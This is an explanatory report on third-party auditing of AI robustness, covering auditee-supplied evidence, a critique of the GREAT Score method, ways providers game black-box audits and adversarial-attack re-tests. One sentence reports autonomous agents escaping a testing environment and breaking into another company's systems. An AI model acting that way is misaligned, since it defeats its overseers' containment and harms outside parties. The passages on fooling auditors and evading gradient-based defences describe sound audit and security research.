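# Third-Party Auditing of AI Robustness: What the Audited Party Supplies and How Auditors Check It

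## What a robustness audit is and what evidence it needs

An AI system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Non-adversarial robustness is resistance to changes that aren't meant to make the system fail, such as fog in front of a camera or a new hospital scanner whose images look unlike the ones the model learned from. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attacks, such as altering a few pixels so that a classifier misreads a picture, or wording a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developer meant to block. Any claim about adversarial robustness needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do.

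A robustness audit assesses whether the available evidence supports a stated claim about a system's robustness. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Most of the difficulty in auditing arises because much of the evidence comes from the organisation under audit, the auditee, which gains from a good result.

### Building a claim

Auditors cannot check the claim "this model is robust" because it leaves open what the model must withstand and how well. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a claim needs: the system or component under assessment, the behaviour it must maintain and the result that counts as a pass (the acceptance criterion), and the condition under which it must maintain that behaviour. The paper's example is an image classifier that must maintain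 a minimum accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise of a stated severity.

To add Gaussian noise, a tester draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero for each pixel and adds it to that pixel's value. The width of the curve, its standard deviation σ, sets the severity. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 gives a visibly grainy picture. Suppose the auditee claims that version 3 of its classifier labels at least 90% of images correctly at that level. The test then computes

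A(σ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + εᵢ) = yᵢ ], with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where f is the classifier, xᵢ a test image, εᵢ the noise, yᵢ the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Almost every letter in that line is open to choice: which version of f, which images and how many, what σ, and who decided that yᵢ was the correct label.

The number of test images also affects whether an auditor can confirm the claim. If the classifier gets 910 of 1,000 noisy images right, the usual 95% margin is about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could be slightly below the claimed 90%. If it gets the same 91% on 10,000 images, the margin is about 0.6 points, and the whole range is above 90%.

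A test with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 supports a claim of robustness only to that noise. Blur, fog and poor lighting each need their own test. Attacks are a harder case, since random noise mostly pushes an image in harmless directions, while an attacker searches for the one small change that changes the model's answer. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness to attacks, counts an image as correct only if no alteration within a set limit makes the model err. Finding such an alteration proves a failure, but a tester who finds none may have searched badly, so measured robust accuracy is generally an upper bound on the true value.

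The claim should also include the version number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, the software around them and users' behaviour keep changing.

### A test and an audit

A test produces the 91% figure, and an auditor checks whether it supports the claim. This means checking whether the test images resemble the ones customers will send, whether the labels are right, whether the auditee tested the version it sells, and whether it set the 90% bar before seeing the result. The finished product may also resize pictures before the classifier receives them, or pass doubtful cases to a person. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that failures can arise in any of these parts, so a figure for the model alone is not enough to verify a claim about the product.

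A system can therefore pass its test and still fail its audit. An auditor can also reach a conclusion without running any test, by examining results that the auditee produced, which are called self-reported results. If the auditor reruns the test, in full or on a sample, and compares the results, that is called re-performance. Self-reported results and re-performance support different degrees of confidence. Accountants already distinguish degrees of confidence in their own work, as limited and reasonable assurance.

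### Who audits, and at whose expense

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) gave an early full statement of the case for having outsiders check developers' claims. It was written by people from some thirty organisations, with OpenAI listed first. The report argued that companies had published dozens of sets of ethics principles, but nobody outside could tell whether they kept to them. It called for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. The evidence had to make a claim probable but did not have to prove it.

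They argue for third-party auditing because developers have fair reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secured access can examine the private material and tell everyone else whether the developer's claim is true. An outsider whose reputation depends on accuracy also has less motive than the developer to distort the answer.

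Brundage and colleagues described four forms auditing could take: an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, auditing wholly inside government, private expert organisations, and internal audits whose results the company at least partly publishes. They said auditees, large firms in the industry or taxpayers would have to pay, but did not choose among them. They thought nobody yet knew how to audit an AI system, though they pointed to the structured safety arguments already common in safety-critical industries. They therefore recommended only a task force to research ways of conducting and funding third-party audits. By 2026 the same lead author was proposing much broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers a developer's security, governance and internal use of its models as well as its claims about particular systems.

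There is still dispute over what makes an auditor a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the convention in other industries. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a contractual counterparty, such as a public body buying the software, or someone the counterparty hires. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific task of auditing, usually against existing standards. One of the paper's third-party examples is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook itself engaged to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

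*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class an audit by a hired body as a second-party audit, because it defines a third party as having no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) would call the hired body an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the auditee has not hired. Because definitions differ, a company can truthfully advertise a third-party audit that it commissioned, scoped and paid for. The only remedy is to state the arrangement each time. This report uses "third-party auditor" for any assessor outside the auditee that reaches its own conclusion, and treats who appointed and paid the auditor as a separate fact to establish.

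### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can check depends on its access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows two terms for types of access from software testing and adds a third.

- With black-box access the auditor sends inputs of its own choosing and sees the outputs.
- With white-box access it can also inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and retrain the model to see what comes out.
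- With outside-the-box access it gets the surrounding material: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results.

Some forms of access fall between the first two, as when a service returns the probability of each answer. An auditor may also be allowed to run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, which partly addresses the fear of leaks.

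Black-box access is enough to repeat the test for the noise claim, but it is a poor basis for an adversarial claim. The strongest attacks on image classifiers generally use the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the model towards an error, and only white-box access supplies those directly. Auditors need outside-the-box access to check whether the test images were in the training data, because neither black-box nor white-box access shows this.

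Cen and Alur nonetheless treat black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. They argue that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning procedure, and so can the same procedure or architecture. An auditor who has studied all of these still does not know how the finished model behaves, whereas a response to a query is evidence about that model. They add that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

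That last step assumes that the auditee returns the real model's real answers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. Goyal, Cen and Ho later studied a related trick in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained a second network to act as the auditor and tell honest answers from substituted ones, varying how much of the model it could see. Access was decisive for this task, and seeing the model's early internal layers helped most. When the auditor's task was to estimate an average gap in predictions between two groups of people, more queries and more computing power mattered more than access did. A noise test also estimates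 an average, so extra queries would probably help a lot there too, provided that the answers are honest. These were small models on artificial tasks, and the effects may differ in size for commercial systems.

### What the auditee supplies

Every kind of material that an auditee supplies can be accurate and still leave the auditor with a wrong belief. This is probably a greater danger than outright fabrication, though it is less obvious.

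*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers, and found that a few companies could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. Every published score came from real votes, but chance affects scores, and the best of 27 equally good variants will on average score about two standard errors above its true level if the chance errors are independent. In the noise example, that would lift a classifier whose true accuracy is 89% to about 91% on 1,000 images, which is above the pass mark. The paper adds that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one the public could use.

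A score also loses its meaning if the model was trained on the test questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites earlier work in which researchers privately rebuilt a public arithmetic test and several model families did up to 13 percent worse on the new version. *NitiBench+* therefore keeps part of its own question set private. A model that does much better on the published part than on the private part has probably trained on the published questions.

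Missing data can make an audit misleading. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and Cen and Alur note that its rules let an employer omit certain records, such as those from particular periods, if it discloses the choice. Applicants who did not state their race or sex are excluded from the corresponding analysis. Robustness data have the same weakness, since an average over all images can hide a collapse in performance on images from one type of camera.

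Logs, the running records of what a system received and returned, cover only the conditions that arose. A year of faultless logs from a sunny city is little evidence of how the system performs in fog. Logs may also span a model update, so that most of the entries come from a version no longer in service.

Documents tend to show that a procedure exists, not that it works. A review of developers' safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that Anthropic had committed to roughly annual third-party reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company with such a policy could truthfully report a clean external review even if no outsider had examined whether its safeguards work. Audited companies can also overstate what a good result shows. Raji and colleagues cite the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised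 100% accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected images of faces.

The auditee also supplies access, and the terms of that access affect what auditors find. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Even if everything the investigators wrote is correct, a reader who knows only that outsiders investigated will overestimate what they could have found.

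Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access a frontier auditor should have. Interviews can reveal things no document records, such as a test that someone dropped halfway. But even an honest engineer knows only part of the system, so if the auditee picks the interviewees, it also decides which parts the interviews cover.

### The 2026 list of requirements

In a study published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list what any robustness audit should cover. They call the items meta-requirements because each one specifies a need but not how to meet it.

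The researchers searched three academic databases and Google Scholar for work published since January 2019 and found 2,890 records. Two researchers independently screened these, cutting them to 606 and then to 88, and scored the remaining records for quality, which left 74. They drew 43 requirements from these, in 16 categories ranging from data quality to staff training. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% expressed agreement or strong agreement, 12.88% were neutral and 5.92% expressed disagreement. By the study's own thresholds, 41 requirements were "strongly supported" and two were "supported".

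The respondents also wrote 586 usable comments, two of which revealed a missing requirement. An AI product often depends on other companies' models, data or cloud services, which the auditee cannot give an auditor access to even if it wants to. The researchers therefore added a 44th requirement, MR-8.4, to identify these external components, assess how their failure or alteration could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. Nobody has rated this requirement because it was added after the survey.

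Five of the others bear directly on evidence from the auditee.

**Access policy (MR-1.7).** Before the audit, a written policy should state what the auditor may inspect, what stays closed, how long access lasts and how each restriction limits the conclusion. Where privacy or confidentiality prevents access, the policy should name any permitted substitute. For example, an auditor with two weeks of black-box access to the noisy-image classifier could report on its accuracy, but would have to add that the audit could not rule out training on the test images.

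**Auditor protocols (MR-1.8)** set out who performs the audit, the order of the steps, the methods and criteria, and the rule for combining the results into one conclusion. It is better to settle that last rule beforehand because results can conflict. For example, the classifier might pass the noise test while one label in twenty proves wrong.

**Independence (MR-2.3).** The audit should disclose who selected the auditor, who funds the auditor and whether the auditor helped to build or run the system. Any relationship that could influence the auditor's judgement must be managed. This wording allows an auditee to choose and pay its own auditor, as long as it does so openly.

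**Logging (MR-11.2).** Logs should record inputs, outputs, the model version, settings and alerts so that an auditor can reconstruct a failure. The auditee should keep them for a defined period and protect them from unauthorised alteration. The auditee's own administrators are usually authorised, so this protection may not prevent them from altering the logs. An auditor who doubts the auditee would want someone other than the auditee to hold a copy, but MR-11.2 does not require this.

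**Reporting (MR-12.2).** The written report should give the claim, the methods, the evidence examined, the findings, the limitations and unresolved problems, and the exact system, data and test conditions to which the conclusion applies. This list has no separate entry for which results the auditor reproduced and which it accepted from the auditee, although readers need that more than almost anything else to decide how far to trust the conclusion.

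Agreement was highest for reporting (86.72%) and logging (84.38%), followed by access policy (79.69%) and auditor protocols (78.12%). It was lowest for independent review (75.78%), on which another fifth of respondents were neutral. If two fewer people had agreed, independent review would have fallen below the 75% threshold for strong support. It is a little surprising that people who work on AI systems agreed least with independent review, but the differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

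The survey provides only weak support for its items. The researchers sent 1,720 invitations through GitHub and LinkedIn and received 143 responses (8.31%), of which they discarded 15. Of the remaining 128 respondents, 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. Only 42 said they had taken part in AI robustness auditing or assessment. The items were also hard to disagree with. Few people would object to checking data quality in an audit, for example, so 81% agreement with such items does little to show that they are the right ones. The researchers also revised the wording after reading the comments, so the ratings apply to earlier versions.

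Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their literature search. To keep the number of results manageable, they required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded much of the technical work on attacks and measurement. The study received funding from Deloitte, which sells audits; the authors state that the firm had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

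The largest gap is that nobody has tried the list in a real audit. The survey shows that practitioners find the requirements relevant, but it cannot show that auditors who follow them will catch misleading scores more often than those who don't, or that two auditors using the list would reach the same verdict on the same classifier.

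## GREAT Score: rating a face-analysis service from the confidence scores it returns

Many companies sell image classification over the internet. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back a confidence score for each possible label. An outside auditor often gets only these scores, and can't run the strongest attacks without the model's gradients. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and IBM Research, proposes a way to rate such a service's adversarial robustness from one set of scores per image. Li, Chen and Ho suggest using it for remote audits of closed systems, and they tried it on six services that guess a person's gender from a face.

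### Computing the score

GREAT Score tries to estimate the average distance between an image and the nearest altered version that makes the classifier give a different answer. The distance is the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the distance is zero. Li and colleagues define the service's true global robustness as the average distance over all the images it might receive. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all the images and finding the smallest harmful change is hard even for one.

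Their substitute has four steps.

1. The auditor picks a class and has an off-the-shelf image generator draw a picture of it. The auditor therefore has a correct label for the picture, and no real person's photograph leaves anyone's hands.
2. The auditor sends the picture to the service, which returns a confidence score for each class.
3. The auditor computes a local score, g = √(π/2) · max( f_c − max_{k≠c} f_k , 0 ), where f_c is the confidence in the correct class and the inner maximum is the highest confidence in any other class.
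4. The auditor repeats this for n pictures and averages the results.

If the service returns 0.8 for the correct class and 0.2 for the other, the margin is 0.6 and the local score is √(π/2) × 0.6, or about 0.75. If it returns them the other way round, the local score is 0. A margin can't exceed 1, so neither a picture's local score nor the average can exceed √(π/2), about 1.253.

Li and colleagues present a proof that the average is a certified lower bound on true global robustness. If the proof holds, a score of 0.75 would mean that an attacker using any method must change a picture by at least 0.75 on average to alter the answer. This would be very useful, since a test with known attacks can only show that those attacks failed. The auditor chooses the pictures and does the arithmetic, but the auditee's computers supply every number that goes into it.

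A second theorem covers the number of pictures. To bring the sample average within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, it asks for

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²

For ε = δ = 0.05, n is about 128,000, since 32e is about 87 and ln 40 is about 3.69. The proof leaves out the factor √(π/2), and restoring it raises n to about 202,000. GREAT Score used 500 pictures per model, for which its theorem guarantees the average only to within 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1.25.

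Sampling error is not the main problem with GREAT Score. The theorem makes it look worse than it is because the theorem is very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result on averages of bounded quantities, needs only about 1,160 pictures for the same precision and gives a margin of about 0.08 for 500. The GREAT Score paper also reports one model's score recomputed on samples of up to 10,000 pictures, and the score was stable from about 500 upwards.

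### The experiments

Li and colleagues first checked the score against rankings based on attacks. They took 17 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, from RobustBench, a public table that ranks models by their accuracy under a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack. They report a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two orderings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the scores they print give 0.62. The method is much faster than an attack because it runs each picture through the model only once, while an attack searches step by step. The paper reports a speed-up of 800 to 2,000 times, though its listed timings give roughly 450 to 1,800.

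Li and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.90 with a step they call calibration. A classifier first produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits, divided by a setting called the temperature, into confidences that add up to 1. A low temperature pushes the confidences towards 0 and 1. Li and colleagues tried four output formulas built from softmax and a related function, the sigmoid. For each formula, they searched for the temperature at which the score best matched the distances found by an attack, then kept the formula with the best match.

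The 0.90 is therefore a fitted figure, and the fitting used an attack that needs the model's gradients, which an auditor of a closed service doesn't have. The result for plain softmax, a very common output formula, is more troubling because the correlation with RobustBench was −0.50 even at its best temperature. Models that held up better under attack tended to get lower scores.

GREAT Score also tests five models for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It reports the correlation as 0.8 in the text and 0.9 in a caption, and the listed scores yield 0.8. A random ordering of five models would reach at least 0.8 one time in fifteen. The generated pictures also seem easier than real ones. When the paper scores the 17 CIFAR-10 models on 500 real test images, 15 score between 8% and 29% lower than on generated pictures, and two score the same.

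For the six gender-classification services, they generated 500 faces in each of four groups and used the confidences each service returned.

| Service | Total | No glasses | Glasses | Drop with glasses | Young faces | Old faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 1.134 | 0.931 | 0.203 | 1.029 | 1.097 |
| ARSA Technology | 0.953 | 1.082 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 0.958 | 1.033 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 1.010 | 0.673 | 0.337 | 0.912 | 1.091 |
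| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.969 | 0.763 | 0.206 | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.662 | 0.950 |
| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.669 | 0.458 | 0.211 | 0.487 | 0.707 |

Every service scored 0.20 to 0.43 lower on faces with eyeglasses, a larger gap than chance can explain with 500 faces per group. Li and colleagues suggest that the services may be relying on glasses as a misleading cue to gender.

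The lower scores for faces with glasses could also come from labeling errors. The generator doesn't take gender as an input, so GREAT Score used a separate classifier's guesses as the correct labels. If that classifier makes more mistakes on faces with glasses, all six services lose points for correct answers. It would have to mislabel about one in six of these faces to explain even the smallest drop by itself. That is a high error rate, but a lower one could still explain part of each drop. Having people check the labels on a few hundred of the faces would settle the question.

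GREAT Score reports one attack on a service, DeepFace, using 100 queries per picture. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. In both pairs, the group with the lower score also had lower accuracy under attack. The paper doesn't give accuracy before the attack. If DeepFace makes more mistakes on faces with glasses even without an attack, that alone would lower both the score and the accuracy under attack.

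### What the proof covers

The constant √(π/2) comes from a sound result about smoothing. If you take any function of a picture with values between 0 and 1, however jagged, and replace its value at each point with its average over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the result can't change by more than √(2/π), about 0.80, per unit of distance. A margin that obeys this limit and starts at 0.6 needs a move of at least 0.6 / 0.80 = 0.75 to reach zero, as in the worked example above. Li and colleagues take the lemma from *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of course notes on randomized smoothing. The notes also warn that smoothing "actually changes the classifier", and only the altered classifier has the guarantee.

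In Appendix C of *GREAT Score*, the Gaussian noise is the latent code z, a list of random numbers that the generator turns into a picture G(z). The service under audit does no smoothing. Averaging the margin over random codes is averaging over Gaussian noise, so the lemma applies to changes in the code. If someone adds the same shift u to every code, the average margin on the pictures G(z + u) changes by at most 0.80 times the size of u. But the next line of the proof is about G(z) + δ, where δ is a change to the finished picture, and no step connects the two. Shifting the code turns one plausible face into another, while an attacker who changes pixels can make pictures that the generator would not produce.

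So the bound covers an average margin as a function of the generator's code, not the deployed classifier or a smoothed version of it in the usual sense. The proof also treats this average as a minimum for each picture, which can't be right, because a picture the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

The theorem fails in a small made-up case. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel and outputs A with confidence 1 if the value is above 0.5, and B with confidence 1 otherwise. Suppose the generator draws A pictures with that pixel at 0.501 and B pictures with it at 0.499. The classifier is always right, so it gets the maximum score, 1.253. Yet changing that pixel by 0.002 is enough to change any of its answers, and its true global robustness is about 0.001.

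An auditor using this method doesn't know how quickly the confidences change as the picture changes. The maximum rate is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed to have a known L, gives the certificate for the L2 norm as the margin divided by L√2. For the same returned confidences of 0.8 and 0.2, the certified distance is 0.42 if L is 1 and 0.004 if L is 100. The value of L for an ordinary trained network is unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound with little computation, but the tutorial explains that this bound is usually so large that the certificate becomes tiny.

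An auditor could get a genuine certificate from a closed service, but it would cover a majority vote over the classifier's answers to many noisy copies of a picture, not the classifier that customers use. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a guarantee for any classifier used in this way. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the same expression that GREAT Score uses, √(π/2) times the gap in confidence, for a classifier smoothed with noise of standard deviation 1. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is ten times the noise that makes a picture visibly grainy, and few classifiers could recognise anything through it. Less noise would give a smaller certified distance. *Lecture 14* suggests 10,000 noisy copies per picture, so 500 pictures would take five million queries.

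Li and colleagues offer some evidence that their bound holds in practice. For 20 generated pictures, the local score was always below the distance at which an attack succeeded, and the averages for all 17 CIFAR-10 models showed the same pattern. But they selected only models that kept some accuracy under attack, which left out the hardest cases. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained without any defence typically lose all their accuracy to changes smaller than 0.5, so their true average distance is below 0.5. Softmax confidences close to 1 would nevertheless give them a score above 1.

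A fully confident model therefore gets 1.253 whether it is fragile or sturdy. The ceiling also hides differences among the sturdiest models. For one of the 17 models, the attack needed an average change of 1.94, which is above the maximum score. The score is a measure of average confidence on synthetic pictures, not a certificate of robustness, though it may still be useful for comparing versions of one model trained and set up in the same way.

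### Raising the score and leaving the model alone

An auditee can raise its score by lowering the softmax temperature, the number that divides the logits. Take two classes whose logits differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.27, and the local score is about 0.58. At a temperature of 0.25, the difference becomes 4, the confidences become 0.98 and 0.02, and the score rises to about 1.21. The same logit is still the larger one, so the service makes the same decision on every picture, and an attacker needs exactly the same alteration as before to change it.

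The calibration in the GREAT Score paper rescaled the outputs of one CIFAR-10 model, listed as Gowal, and raised its score from 0.124 to 1.116. The model gave the same answers before and after, so its true robustness can't have grown ninefold.

This makes it hard to rank the six services from the table. If Inferdo had the same margin on every face, a temperature of about 0.41 would raise its total from 0.580 to Baidu's 1.048. Nothing suggests that any of the six chose its temperature to impress an auditor. Companies set temperatures for ordinary reasons, such as making stated confidence match actual accuracy, so two honest companies could run the same model and get very different scores. Comparisons between groups within one service are safer, because the same temperature applies to every face.

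An auditor can undo some of this. With two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of the confidences recovers the scaled logit difference. The auditor can then choose its own temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on pictures with trustworthy labels. Doing this for every service would put them on one scale, but it would not close the gap in the proof.

Even that correction fails if the service rounds its confidence scores, because the auditor can't recover the original figures. For example, rounding 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0 raises the local score from 0.75 to 1.253. Rounding to one decimal place can shift a two-class score by up to 0.125. If the service returns only a label and the auditor counts it as full confidence, the score is just accuracy multiplied by 1.253.

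Withheld answers can matter even more in *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024), the follow-up to GREAT Score. *Retention Score* applies the same formula to models that take a picture and a text prompt and write a reply. A second model judges how likely the reply is to be toxic, and the margin between "non-toxic" and "toxic" replaces the margin between classes. Google's Gemini Pro Vision had a setting for how much harmful content to block, and Li, Chen and Ho recorded a toxicity of zero for each blocked reply. The average score was 0.247 with blocking off, 1.193 at the lowest level of blocking and 1.245 at the highest, just under the maximum possible.

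Counting blocked replies as safe is defensible, since a user who gets no reply gets no toxic reply. But a service that blocked everything would score a perfect 1.253, and the score doesn't measure how well the filter holds up against someone trying to get past it. An auditee could raise its score fivefold by turning the filter up for the audit, then turn it down for its customers. An auditor should report the number of blocked replies separately and record which setting customers get.

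*Retention Score* also gives a reason to doubt comparisons between groups. The score ranked three open models in the same order as an image attack did, but within one of them, LLaVA, it ranked four groups in nearly the opposite order from the attack. Prompts paired with men's faces had the lowest score, which should indicate the least robustness, yet the attack succeeded least often on them.

Li, Chen and Ho have since extended the approach to text-only language models in *GRE Score* (2026), using a margin in refusal scores. They tested eight models and report a ranking consistent with an attack-based benchmark, at five to eight times the speed. They again describe the result as a robustness certificate. The temperature problem probably carries over, because a judge model's refusal score depends on how the judge turns its logits into probabilities, but here the auditor can at least choose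 and run the judge.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

So far the auditee has treated the auditor and customers alike, but it can also treat the auditor differently. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists this among the known ways to game a black-box audit, along with biased samples and fair-looking explanations. Most of the research concerns fairness, but an auditee can game a robustness score built from returned outputs in the same way.

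In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how many answers a provider must change to cheat an audit. Their auditor compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to each of two groups, and fails the provider if the gap is too wide. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider whose gap exceeds the limit by 0.01 can pass by changing two answers. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran those searches itself and deleted what it found.

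A service can cheat on GREAT Score without changing any of its labels. Suppose the pass mark is 0.60 and a service scores 0.58 on each of 500 pictures. It can pass by reporting full confidence on 15 of them. The auditor's pictures may also be easy to recognise, because they all come from a public face generator while most customers send photographs.

One defence is to plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already has. If the provider can't tell canaries from other queries, the auditor's chance of catching an alteration is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k, where m is the number of altered answers out of n, and k is the number of canaries. With two alterations in 400 answers and 20 canaries, that chance is under 10%. For GREAT Score, the auditor would also have to check the canaries' confidence scores, since the labels would all be correct.

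Godinot and colleagues propose requiring the provider to answer many more queries and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it wants, using a cryptographic technique that hides its selection. Because the provider doesn't know which answers those are, it has to falsify many more to cheat, and the auditor is far more likely to catch it with canaries.

Sending more queries cannot replace outside information. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one interface, controlled by the platform, cannot detect any manipulation that brings the result within the threshold. The audit's conclusion therefore applies only to the interface, not to the product. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) examines how far a platform could still change its model if it must stay consistent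 with the answers it has already given. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the outside information is a set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect for the task, so answers far from all of them suggest dishonesty.

With a commercial face service, the auditor can more simply open an ordinary customer account, send the same pictures through it at another time, and compare the confidences. This works only as long as the provider can't link the account to the auditor. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) describes a similar comparison for a different fraud, in which a reseller claims to use an expensive classifier but secretly answers with a cheap one. The client sends identical inputs to the reseller and the genuine supplier and compares the results.

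All these checks compare the answers the auditor receives with those customers receive, or with those an honest model would plausibly give. A company that lowers the temperature for everyone treats the auditor and customers alike, and its labels remain plausible. The canaries, the hidden selection and the second account would therefore detect nothing wrong, even though the score would be too high.

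## Published robustness figures and what happened when outsiders re-tested them

Researchers who invent a defence against adversarial attacks usually publish a robust accuracy for it. They run the test themselves and gain from a high figure, so they are in much the same position as an auditee. Unlike most companies, they often release the model or its code, and since about 2017 other researchers have used that white-box access to re-test their claims. The results are probably the best record of how well self-reported robustness holds up in independent tests. They mostly concern image classifiers and one threat model, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

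### How an honest test gives too high a figure

The standard test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a test picture x and repeats one update many times:

x ← Proj( x + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) ) )

L is the loss, which rises as the classifier f does worse on the correct label y. Each update moves every pixel by α in the direction that the gradient ∇ₓL gives, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

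The developer chooses α, the number of repetitions and the loss, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct label, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. If the computer rounds p to exactly 1, the attack doesn't move. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD with this loss left a robust accuracy of 79.67%. A version of PGD whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits left 41.16%. A low softmax temperature, which inflates a GREAT Score, can therefore also disable a gradient attack.

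Some defences hide the gradient by design. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the classifier receives the picture. A slightly changed pixel almost always rounds to the same level, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, but the classifier behind the rounding is as fragile as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack such defences by rounding the picture as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. When a defence transforms the picture at random, the gradient points a different way each time, so they average it over many draws. When a long chain of computation shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is useless, they rewrite the problem to avoid the chain.

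An attack can fail because it doesn't work properly, and a developer can easily mistake that for robustness. The developer's own results often contain warning signs, and Athalye and colleagues list several. A single-step attack shouldn't beat one that takes many steps, a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient-based attack missed. Loosening the limit on changes to the image should let more attacks succeed, and removing it should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, reports that one attack with no effective limit still left accuracy at 16%, which showed that the attack was failing. An auditor can apply most of these checks without access to the model, provided that the auditee supplies results for several attacks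 and several limits instead of one headline figure.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model, and reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy. The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly.

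By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, an attack designed for that particular defence, up from a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using well-known techniques. They contacted the developers before publication, and all but one team, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

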